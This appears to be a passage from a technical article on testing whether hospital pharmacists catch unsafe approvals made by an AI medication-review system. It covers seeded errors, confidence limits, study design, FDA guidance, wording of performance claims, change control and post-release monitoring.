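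In *Lessons Learned from Medical Device User Interface Design*, Israelski, then a human-factors director at the drug company AbbVie, gives a reason why FDA does not rely on numerical pass marks. He says that some manufacturers reported beating a numerical target but did not explain the risk from the failures they had seen. His example of a target is that 90% of first-time users with minimal training will program an infusion pump in under five minutes. A manufacturer could meet that target without knowing why the other 10% failed or whether their patients would have been harmed.

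### What a perfect score proves

Suppose all 15 pharmacists in a validation test hold the one unsafe order in their queue. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be much higher. If each pharmacist misses such an order with probability p, the chance that n pharmacists all catch it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

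For 15 pharmacists, the limit is 18%, which means that a screen on which pharmacists miss 18% of such orders would still produce a perfect score in one test out of 20.

| Independent trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

With one miss in 59 trials, the upper limit rises to almost 8%. To keep the limit below 5% while allowing for one miss, a team needs 93 trials.

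In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA says manufacturers typically evaluate their main results with two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% on each side. Under this stricter standard, the limit for 15 successes is 22%, and the two larger sample sizes rise from 59 to 72 and from 299 to 368. Either convention is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing the data and reports its choice.

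All these figures assume independent trials, such as 59 pharmacists who each face one unsafe order. A team cannot replace the 59 pharmacists with 15 who each face four unsafe orders, because a pharmacist who skims one order will probably skim the next.

### Lessons from reader studies

The reader study, used in radiology, is the most developed method for measuring how people perform with software advice. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to run one for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. It doesn't cover the pharmacist's screen, but most of the method applies there too.

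In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every case independently, both with and without the software. FDA says this design gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. That matters in radiology, where confirmed cancers are scarce. A hospital with months of old medication orders may be short of pharmacists rather than cases. It could give different pharmacists different sets of orders, so that the results cover more kinds of error.

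For most image-marking software, FDA prefers a comparison with ordinary reading without the software. It also wants the study to follow the intended workflow. If the software acts as a second reader, clinicians can judge each case without the marks and then see them in the same session. If the marks are visible from the start, as the AI's approvals are on the pharmacist's screen, clinicians should do the reading without software in a separate session.

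People who judge the same cases twice may remember them. FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions, unless the manufacturer has data to support a different gap. To compare an old screen with a new one, half of the pharmacists could start with the old screen and half with the new, then switch after the washout period. If everyone started with the old screen, better results with the new one might come from practice.

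Pharmacists may still remember a striking case after four weeks, such as a patient whose kidneys failed overnight. The team could instead prepare two sets of orders of similar difficulty and use a different set in each session. It would then need four groups of pharmacists, to vary which screen comes first and which set goes with each screen. A study of one screen's catch rate needs only one session, so it needs no washout.

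### Establishing which decisions are wrong

Every order needs a reference answer, meaning an independent judgment of whether the order is safe. FDA recommends masking in both directions. For the pharmacist's screen, this means the experts who judge the orders should not know what the AI or the participating pharmacists decided, and the pharmacists should not know the experts' judgments. An expert who sees the AI's approval first may be as inclined as anyone else to agree with it.

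Experts will disagree about some orders. Dropping those orders would make the test easier, since they are likely to be the hard ones. FDA describes a similar problem with software that rejects poor-quality images. If the rejected images are really difficult cases, the software looks more accurate than it is. The agency suggests repeating the analysis with the worst-case assumption that the software would have failed on all of them. The hospital's team could do the same by counting every disputed approval as a missed error and checking whether its conclusion still holds.

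The scoring rules must also be set before the study begins. The team can score most cases from the system's log. Others may require people to judge whether a hold came in time or was for the right reason. For reader studies, FDA advises reporting how many people did the scoring, their qualifications and instructions, and how the team resolved their disagreements.

### Planting errors in the queue

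A seeded error is a known wrong AI decision that the team places among the cases to see whether operators catch it. Without seeded errors, a study of a good AI system would take far too long. This table shows how much work one pharmacist would have to do to meet 15 unsafe approvals, at 60 orders an hour:

| Share of approvals that are unsafe | Orders to review | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 7,500 | 125 |
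| 2% | 750 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 300 | 5 |
| 10% | 150 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 60 | 1 |

A higher share of errors saves time but makes the result less realistic, because people tend to miss a larger proportion of errors when errors are rare. FDA allows enrichment, which adds extra abnormal cases, and stress tests, which add unusually difficult ones. It acknowledges that both will probably change how readers perform, so the manufacturer has to weigh the time saved against the bias.

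No share of unsafe approvals is right for every study, but about 5% seems a reasonable compromise for the main test, with a smaller group of pharmacists working at a lower share. If the second group's catch rate is much lower, the main result is too optimistic. Similar rates are somewhat reassuring, although even a 1% share would be five times that of a hospital where one approval in 500 is unsafe.

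The kinds of errors planted in a test can distort the result as much as their number. Suppose pharmacists catch 95% of simple overdoses but 60% of doses that became unsafe after a new laboratory result. If four out of five of the AI's real errors are of the second kind, pharmacists would catch 67% of errors in use. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give a catch rate of 77.5%, and a team that planted only simple overdoses could report 95%.

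FDA advises against selecting extra cases based on how the software performs on them. A study of catch rates cannot follow this advice literally, because it needs decisions the AI got wrong. To avoid picking convenient ones, the team can run the AI on past orders that the developers never used, have experts find the unsafe approvals, and draw the seeded errors at random from those. If there are too few, the team can create similar ones and have the experts confirm that they are plausible. It should report how many it created, since invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

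### Repeated decisions by the same person

Suppose 20 pharmacists each review a queue with 15 seeded errors and together catch 285 of the 300, or 95%. If all 300 decisions were independent, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval would start at 92.5%, and the developer could claim a catch rate of at least 90%.

The decisions are not independent, because some pharmacists are more careful than others. Statisticians describe this clustering with a correlation, r. It is 0 if knowing that a pharmacist missed one error tells nothing about her other decisions, and 1 if each pharmacist catches either everything or nothing. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the result:

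Design effect = 1 + (errors per pharmacist − 1) × r = 1 + 14r

Dividing 300 by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information. The lower limit is then 95% − 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ that number).

| r | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions | Approximate lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 125 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 58 | 89% |

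The claim of "at least 90%" passes at r = 0.1 and fails at r = 0.3, although the pharmacists caught the same 285 errors. It passes only if r is below about 0.22. These two values are only illustrations because r seems to have no established value for reviewing AI decisions, so a team has to estimate it from its own data.

The estimate depends on how the 15 misses are spread across the pharmacists. If 15 pharmacists miss one error each and five miss none, there is no sign that misses cluster by pharmacist. If three pharmacists miss five each and the other 17 miss none, r is about 0.26, and the claim fails. The second pattern should worry a hospital regardless of the claim, because three of its 20 pharmacists let through a third of the unsafe approvals they saw.

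In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA makes the same point about repeated measurements of one patient. Ignoring the correlation between them can make intervals too narrow. FDA mentions the bootstrap as one remedy. In this study, the analyst would repeatedly draw 20 pharmacists at random from the original 20, allowing repeats and keeping each person's decisions together, and see how much the catch rate varies from draw to draw.

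The formula above is also a rough approximation that sets the lower limit too high when catch rates are high. It assumes that errors in the estimate follow a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor fit near 100%. If the pharmacists had caught all 300 errors, the formula would give a lower limit of 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. A Wilson interval is more accurate near 0% or 100%. For the observed catch rate, it gives a lower limit of 89.7% when r = 0.1 and 86% when r = 0.3, so the claim fails at both values, though it would pass at r = 0.05. The developer therefore has to choose the method in advance, so that it can't pick whichever one lets the claim pass.

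Misses can also cluster by case. If all 20 pharmacists saw the same 15 errors, the 15 misses might come from 15 pharmacists letting the same order through. No pharmacist would have missed more than one error, so r would look harmless. But the screen would have failed badly on that kind of order, and a test with different errors might give a very different catch rate. For reader studies, FDA asks for intervals that account for differences between readers and between cases, and for uncertainty in the reference answers where appropriate. Software for studies with multiple readers and cases can account for at least the first two, but it can't make 15 errors represent all the mistakes an AI might make.

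### Choosing the number of pharmacists

Adding pharmacists helps more than adding errors per pharmacist. At r = 0.3, doubling the errors per pharmacist from 15 to 30 would raise the approximate lower limit only from 89.4% to 89.6%. Spreading the original 300 errors over 60 pharmacists, with five each, would raise it to 91.3%.

A team also needs to allow for chance variation in its results. The next table shows how many pharmacists would give the developer an 80% chance of supporting a claim of at least 90% with the Wilson method, assuming the true catch rate is 95%. The session lengths assume that 5% of approvals are unsafe and that pharmacists review 60 orders an hour.

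| Errors per pharmacist | Session | Pharmacists if r = 0.1 | Pharmacists if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 h 40 min | 67 | 105 |
| 10 | 3 h 20 min | 46 | 89 |
| 15 | 5 h | 39 | 83 |

If r is 0.3, cutting the errors from 15 to 10 requires only six more pharmacists and shortens each session by a third. These figures are still minimums because they leave out differences between cases.

Claiming a lower catch rate requires far fewer pharmacists. With ten errors per pharmacist and r = 0.3, the developer would need about 29 pharmacists to claim a catch rate of at least 85%, and about 16 to claim at least 80%. The estimate of r would be unreliable with so few people, so recruiting a few more would be sensible. A small project may do better with a well-supported claim of 80% than a weakly supported claim of 90%.

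*How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues) describes a gap between manufacturers' need to control costs and regulators' need for representative data. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* compares the cost of adding participants with the expected loss that their data could prevent, given the results from earlier participants. For a needle-free adrenaline injector, results from the first 20 people implied an optimal sample of 100. The method counts the manufacturer's losses, so a hospital that also counted harm to patients might want more.

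### A protocol for the pharmacist's screen

This example tests the claim that pharmacists catch at least 90% of unsafe approvals and wrongly hold no more than 5% of safe ones. A hospital might reasonably choose other thresholds.

1. **Validation test.** The team tests 15 pharmacists, and 15 people from any other user group with critical tasks, on the final design. It corrects the faults it finds and tests the corrections. It then freezes the versions of the screen and the AI.
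2. **Pilot.** Six pharmacists who will take no further part try out a full session. The team checks the timing and asks whether they could guess which orders it had planted.
3. **Written plan.** Before the main study, the team records the thresholds, the definition of a catch, the number of participants, the method for calculating intervals and the reasons for which it may exclude data. It dates the plan and keeps every later version. The developer of a medical device can also ask FDA to comment on a draft of the validation protocol.
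4. **Recruitment.** The team recruits 120 pharmacists from at least ten hospitals, since colleagues at one hospital share habits and training. It draws names at random from staff lists where it can, because volunteers may be unusually keen. The sample includes new and experienced staff from day and night shifts, and nobody who helped to design the screen.
5. **Training.** Participants take the course that ordinary users will take, then practise on orders that do not appear in the test. At least a day passes before the session. They learn that the AI can be wrong, but not how often. An ethics board reviews the study and the consent form.
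6. **Orders.** Experts who cannot see the AI's decisions judge all the orders. The team assembles 60 unsafe approvals from the AI's real mistakes. Ninety pharmacists, chosen at random, each review 200 approvals that include ten of the 60. The other 30 pharmacists review 200 approvals with only two unsafe ones.
7. **Session.** Each pharmacist works for 3 hours 20 minutes at the normal pace, with scripted telephone calls and laboratory results that arrive partway through. Half of the sessions take place at the end of a shift. The unsafe approvals appear at random points. Staff in the room do not know which orders are unsafe, so they cannot give anything away.
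8. **Scoring.** The log counts a hold as a catch only if it reaches the cabinet before the scheduled dose. Interviews come after the session and do not change the score.

The main group reviews 900 unsafe approvals. Pharmacists have to catch at least 844 of them for the lower limit to reach 90% if r turns out to be 0.3, or at least 835 if r is 0.1. The claim also has to pass when the team repeats the analysis with differences between cases included, and it has to meet the limit on needless holds. With 190 safe approvals per pharmacist and r = 0.1, the 17,100 safe approvals provide only about as much information as 860 independent decisions. A false override rate of 3% would then have an upper limit of about 4.4%, which passes.

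The 30 pharmacists in the second group see 60 unsafe approvals between them. That is too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, but enough to detect a fall from 95% to 75%. The plan should specify in advance how large a fall would block the claim.

The team does not look at the catch rate until the last session is over. If it checked after every ten pharmacists and stopped at the first good result, it would have many chances to pass by luck. It may stop early for failure, because after 73 misses the main group cannot reach the threshold even with no clustering. It may also replace a pharmacist whose session breaks down for a reason listed in the plan, such as a power cut. In a validation test, FDA accepts that unrealistic conditions caused some errors if interviews support this. In the performance study, misses explained this way still count, because otherwise the team could choose which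 ones to excuse.

If the screen fails, the team can change it and run the study again, but the new study needs new pharmacists and new unsafe approvals. Otherwise the team might only have adapted the design to the 60 errors it already knew. The team also reports every attempt, because a screen with a true catch rate just below 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing one study by luck, but about a 12% chance of passing at least one of five.

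## How should the claim be worded, and when does it lapse?

Suppose that in a successful performance study of the pharmacist's screen, the 90 pharmacists in the main group catch 855 of 900 seeded errors (95%) and wrongly hold 3% of the safe orders. Even if misses cluster strongly by pharmacist (r = 0.3), the lower limit for the catch rate is about 91%, so the developer can claim a catch rate of at least 90%. But if the documentation still describes the screen only as "human-factors certified", a hospital learns neither the result nor the conditions behind it.

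### Setting out the argument

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim to its evidence, with its assumptions listed. Engineers write these cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, where no single test can establish safety.

The main claim for the pharmacist's screen would be that pharmacists who use it with this AI catch at least 90% of unsafe approvals and wrongly hold no more than 5% of safe ones. The developer divides this into smaller claims and argues that if they are all true, so is the main one. Each smaller claim has evidence, an assumption, and at least one doubt that could overturn it, which engineers call a defeater.

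| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows what pharmacists need | Automated tests and a comparison with the task analysis | Laboratory results arrive on time | Results from outside laboratories never reach the screen |
| Pharmacists can hold an order and confirm the hold | Validation test with 15 pharmacists | The hospital installs the version they used | A later update moved the hold button |
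| Pharmacists notice unsafe approvals and leave safe ones alone | Performance study with 90 pharmacists | The seeded errors resemble the AI's real ones | Participants could tell which orders the team had planted |
| The hospital's wards resemble the test | Staff rosters and order counts | Each pharmacist gets about 60 orders an hour | On some nights one pharmacist gets 200 |
| Someone will notice if any of this changes | A monitoring plan with a named person in charge | The log records every hold | Nobody reads the log |

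Some evidence contradicts a claim directly, such as a ward audit in which pharmacists missed a third of the unsafe approvals. Other evidence removes the reason to believe a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if every planted order in a study had an unusual patient number, pharmacists could have spotted those orders by the number alone. They might still be good at catching errors, but the study would no longer be evidence of it.

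If the developer hasn't tested the interface with users, the second and third rows have no evidence. The developer knows only that the kidney result appears on the screen and that the hold button works. To reach the main claim, the developer would have to assume how pharmacists will behave, as Boeing did with pilots. More automated tests would strengthen the first row but add no evidence to the other two.

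A validation test with 15 pharmacists would supply only some of the missing evidence, because it is too small to support the 90% claim. The developer would have to describe the test instead of making that claim.

An assurance case can also become paperwork that fails to identify real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. A developer who assumes the screen works could make the same mistake. One protection is to have someone outside the team look for reasons to doubt the claim, and to publish any that remain unresolved.

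### Matching the words to the evidence

The project's original claim is "The review screen is human-factors certified." The table shows how the developer could reword it, depending on the evidence. The version numbers and results are hypothetical.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | The project's sentence, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "Designed with reference to IEC 62366-1" | Notes that show which parts of the standard the team used | "We designed the screen with reference to IEC 62366-1. We have not tested it with pharmacists." |
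| "Conforms to IEC 62366-1, by our own declaration" | Complete records of the standard's process, including the summative evaluation | "We declare that our design process for screen 2.3 conformed to IEC 62366-1, as amended in 2020." |
| "Reviewed against guidelines" | The reviewers' report and a record of the corrections | "Two human-factors specialists checked screen 2.3 against the guidelines listed here. We corrected the 14 problems they found." |
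| "Tested with 15 pharmacists on these critical tasks" | A validation report that explains every use error and close call | "In a simulated shift, 15 hospital pharmacists used screen 2.3 to notice, check and hold an unsafe order, and to confirm the hold. Our report describes every error." |
| "Operators caught at least X% of seeded errors under these conditions" | A performance study with a plan that the team wrote in advance | "In simulated shifts at 60 orders an hour, 90 pharmacists using screen 2.3 with AI model 5.1 caught 95% of seeded errors (lower confidence limit 91%) and wrongly held 3% of safe orders." |
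| "Certified by body Y against requirement Z" | A certificate whose scope includes this screen and this model | "Body Y certified screen 2.3 with AI model 5.1 against scheme Z, which requires a catch rate of at least 90% in a test with pharmacists." |

With the last wording, the developer should state what Z requires, because few buyers will look it up.

The developer can't claim "at least 95%", because the observed 95% has a lower limit of 91%.

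The developer also can't turn the result into a claim about one group of pharmacists. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA recommends that manufacturers who make a performance claim about a subgroup include enough people from it in the study to support the claim statistically. If 20 of the 90 pharmacists worked nights, they would be too few to support the claim "night pharmacists catch at least 90%", even if they did well.

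The claim's tense also affects when it lapses. A past-tense claim, such as "Ninety pharmacists caught 95% of seeded errors in June 2026", stays true if it was true then. A present-tense claim, such as "Pharmacists catch at least 90% of unsafe approvals", lapses when the screen, the AI or the work changes enough. The past-tense claim can still mislead if the developer prints it beside a download link for a new version.

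### What the full claim should name

One sentence cannot hold every condition, so it should link to a fuller statement. For the pharmacist's screen, that might contain:

- **Software:** screen 2.3 and AI model 5.1, with the alert threshold at its default setting.
- **Operators:** 90 pharmacists from ten hospitals, with their range of experience, and nobody from the design team.
- **Training:** the ordinary one-hour online course, at least a day before the session.
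- **Setting:** a simulated ward with scripted telephone calls, with half of the sessions at the end of a shift.
- **Workload:** 200 approvals in 3 hours 20 minutes.
- **AI errors:** 5% of approvals were unsafe. The team drew on 60 real mistakes by the model: 48 simple overdoses and 12 doses that a new laboratory result had made unsafe.
- **Results:** pharmacists caught 711 of 720 simple overdoses (99%) and 144 of 180 doses made unsafe by a new result (80%). They wrongly held 3% of safe approvals. Where only 1% of approvals were unsafe, 30 other pharmacists caught 54 of 60.
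- **People and money:** who ran the study, who paid for it, their ties to the developer, and any earlier studies that failed.
- **Dates:** when the study took place and when the developer will next review the claim.

The results by type of error may be the most useful entry. The overall 95% does not show that pharmacists caught only 80% of the orders where a laboratory result had changed, which is the kind of error in the blood-thinner case. The 80% is a rough figure because it comes from only 12 different orders.

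The statement should also describe the pharmacists' authority and support. Gaube and colleagues say oversight depends on human, technical and organizational factors, and the organizational ones include available time and clear responsibilities. They warn that bad arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. If pharmacists in the study could hold any order on their own authority, the result may not apply in a hospital where each hold needs a doctor's consent.

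Two reporting standards can help the developer avoid omissions. ISO/IEC 25062, published in 2006, defines the Common Industry Format, a standard layout for usability test reports. It covers the product, participants, tasks, test environment, method and results, so that a buyer can judge how far the test resembles their own situation. ISO/IEC 25066, published in 2016, covers a wider range of evaluations, including inspections by experts. ISO revises and replaces its standards, so the developer should check the ISO catalogue and name the edition it followed.

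The format suits a review interface only if the developer defines success as more than completing the task. Usability reports often give the share of participants who completed a task, but a pharmacist can complete a review of all 200 orders and still miss every unsafe one.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers early, small-scale studies of AI decision support in real patient care, so it fits a trial on a working ward better than a simulation. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. These include who the users were, how they learned to use the system, how often they departed from its advice, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. Most of these details are worth reporting for a simulation too.

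Neither document sets a minimum catch rate. A "DECIDE-AI compliant" badge could be as misleading as a "human-factors certified" one, because a developer can report a poor result completely and honestly.

In its draft guidance, FDA wants study plans to explain how the team will record which version of the AI each case involved, and to account for everyone who enrolled. Any developer could copy both steps. Without them, an update halfway through the study could mix two systems into one catch rate, or the developer could quietly leave out the pharmacists who did badly.

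### What ends the claim

The claim lapses when a change could plausibly affect whether pharmacists catch errors. Several kinds of change can do this:

- **The screen changes.** If an update moves the kidney result back into a side panel, the old catch rate no longer applies. A corrected spelling mistake wouldn't matter. The developer should write down the reason for each such judgment, because a designer may regard a new color for the "approved" tick as trivial when it makes the AI look more certain.
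- **The users change.** A result from hospital pharmacists doesn't cover pharmacy technicians, or a hospital that drops the training course.
- **The workload rises.** The study supports claims about roughly 60 orders an hour.
- **The AI's errors change.** This can happen without a new version of the model. If the hospital opens a kidney unit, the same AI will probably approve more doses that a recent test result has made unsafe.
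- **The AI itself changes**, through a new model or a different alert threshold.

Treating an improved model as an exception can be a mistake, even though a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch. The next table shows why by applying the results for each type of error to 100,000 orders under the current AI and two possible replacements. It assumes that pharmacists catch each type of error as often as before, and its results are rounded.

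| | Current AI | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple overdoses approved | 160 | 20 | 20 |
| Doses approved despite a new laboratory result | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| All unsafe approvals | 200 | 60 | 100 |
| Unsafe approvals that pharmacists catch | 190 | 52 | 84 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 86% | 84% |
| Unsafe orders that get through | 10 | 8 | 16 |

Both new models make far fewer dangerous mistakes than the current one. With model A, slightly fewer unsafe orders reach patients, but the claim of "at least 90%" is no longer true. Model B makes half as many of these mistakes, but more unsafe orders reach patients because it eliminates most of the ones that pharmacists were good at catching.

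The developer can do this calculation in an afternoon without recruiting anyone. The result is probably optimistic, because pharmacists may miss a larger share of each type of error as errors become rarer, and only a new test would show how much larger. The calculation is therefore more reliable when it shows that a claim has lapsed than when it suggests that the claim still holds.

Not every change requires another study with 120 pharmacists. If the developer changes only the confirmation message, a small test of that message may be enough. If the developer switches to model A, it might test pharmacists only on orders with new laboratory results, since those now account for two-thirds of the errors. The developer could report that result on its own while a larger study runs, but shouldn't combine it with the old figure for overdoses as if one study had produced both.

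### Planning changes in advance

Medical-device rules offer a way to prepare for updates. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025), FDA recommends a plan with three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their effects. FDA reviews the plan with the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

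FDA gave worked examples in the previous edition, from December 2024, which manufacturers should check against the August 2025 text. One concerns software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects true emergencies about as well as the original, within a margin set beforehand. An update that meets those conditions needs no new application. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer has to apply again to advertise this.

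In another example, primary-care staff use a program that analyzes pictures of skin lesions, and the manufacturer wants to offer a version to patients. FDA would require a new application because the plan did not consider the risks of patients using the program themselves.

Several of the 2024 recommendations would suit any review interface. One is that the manufacturer compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, to prevent a slow decline. If each update could lower a catch rate by up to two percentage points from the previous version, five updates could take it from 95% to 85%. Limiting the drop to two points below the original would keep the rate at 93% or higher. Another recommendation is that when an update fails its test, the manufacturer record the failure and not release the update. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause outside the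 plan.

FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether tests on stored data are enough, or whether users need to interact with the changed device. If the plan for the medication AI required only that a new model approve fewer unsafe orders in a stored test set, Models A and B would both pass without a pharmacist using the review interface.

A stricter plan could require that no type of unsafe approval become more common, and that pharmacists test the new model before its release if the recalculated catch rate drops below 90%. Model B fails the first rule, while model A would satisfy it but trigger the test. The developer would have to set these rules before training the model, because it would be hard to delay a finished model that everyone regards as an improvement.

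Automatic updates make such rules harder to apply. FDA is willing to consider these updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much they can change the device. It also distinguishes updates that are the same everywhere from those that adapt the device to one hospital. If the medication AI adapts separately to each of ten hospitals, the hospitals will soon have ten slightly different systems, and one catch rate may not describe them all.

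In a webinar on the 2024 edition, FDA explained that a plan applies only to the version of the device that the agency authorized with it. If the manufacturer makes a significant change that the plan doesn't mention, such as redesigning a screen, it must submit a new application and include the plan again.

To keep users informed, FDA recommends labelling that describes the changes made so far and the device's current performance, for instance with a version history. It advises against describing changes that the available version doesn't contain, since that would mislead people. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't advertise study results for a new model while hospitals are still running the old one.

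Developers outside medicine can write a similar plan without sending it to anyone. Their greater difficulty may be that they don't control the AI. A university's exam-grading screen might use an outside company's language model, which that company could replace overnight. The developer can ask the supplier for a fixed version and a warning before any change. If the supplier refuses, the developer should limit the claim to dates when it knows which model was running.

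### Monitoring the screen in use

A change control plan covers changes that the developer chooses to make, but other changes happen on the ward without anyone deciding on them. In its draft guidance, FDA recommends that manufacturers monitor an AI device after release for changes in performance and their possible causes, including different patients, missing or corrupted data, and changes in who the users are or how they behave. The hospital's AI is part of a highly automated process with little human involvement, and FDA notes that people may be less likely to notice a decline in a device's performance under those conditions.

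FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. It may require a plan for some new types of device and for some devices that need full approval. A hospital should therefore ask whether the developer has a plan and who receives the monitoring results.

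How often pharmacists hold orders is the simplest thing to monitor, but it is hard to interpret. If holds fall from 40 per 1,000 approvals to 20, the AI may be approving fewer unsafe orders, or pharmacists may be checking less carefully. A log of how often they open the laboratory panel would give a clue. To settle the matter, an expert would have to check a random sample of the orders that pharmacists did not hold. If one of these approvals in 500 is unsafe, the expert would need to check about 5,000 to find ten.

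The hospital can reduce this work by checking only high-risk drugs for patients whose test results have recently changed. It would learn about the most dangerous cases, though not the overall catch rate. It can also give every claim an expiry date, such as a year after the study, unless monitoring supports an extension. No evidence supports a year in particular, but staff turnover and workload change gradually, and with an expiry date someone at least has to review them.

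### Seeded errors in live work

Airports use a more direct method called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. The screener doesn't know which images contain an artificial threat. If she reports one, the software displays a message that it was a test, and she examines the real image before the bag continues. A message also appears if she misses one. The software records what each screener caught and missed.

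This measures detection during ordinary work, with real queues and fatigue. It also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, because a missed weapon usually leaves no trace. Screeners see threats more often than they would naturally, which may counteract the tendency to miss rare targets.

The hospital could do something similar with unsafe approvals. At 60 orders an hour, a pharmacist sees 480 in an eight-hour shift, and about one of them is a real unsafe approval. If the software added one seeded error per shift, 20 pharmacists working 20 shifts a month would see 400 seeded errors a month. That would be enough to detect a large fall in the catch rate within a month or two, even though some pharmacists miss more than others.

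The drawbacks are greater than at an airport. A seeded order must never reach the dispensing cabinet, the ward or a patient's record, so it can exist only on the review screen. The software has to identify it as a test as soon as the pharmacist holds it, so that she doesn't telephone a nurse about a patient who doesn't exist. Each test also takes her time away from real orders. Worst of all, she might see a real unsafe approval, assume it's a test, and feel no urgency about it. The hospital would need to tell staff to treat every suspicious order as real, and check that they do.

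The measurements can also be wrong. Airport screeners may learn to recognize pictures that the software reuses, and pharmacists might recognize invented patients, especially on a small ward where they know everyone, which would make the catch rate look better than it is. If managers use the results to punish people, pharmacists may try harder to spot tests than to check orders. It would probably help to agree in advance that the results are for improving the screen and the training. Seeded errors also don't measure needless holds, so the hospital would still have to review a sample of the orders that pharmacists stopped.

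Exam grading is an easier place to start. The software could add an old exam with a deliberately wrong grade to the lecturer's queue and remove it before the university publishes results, so no student would receive the wrong grade. An error in the check itself would do little harm.

Seeding also becomes a condition of the claim. A pharmacist who sees two unsafe approvals per shift, one of them artificial, may stay more alert than a colleague who sees only one. If a hospital measures a catch rate with seeded errors and then stops seeding to save time, the rate may fall, and the hospital will no longer be measuring it.
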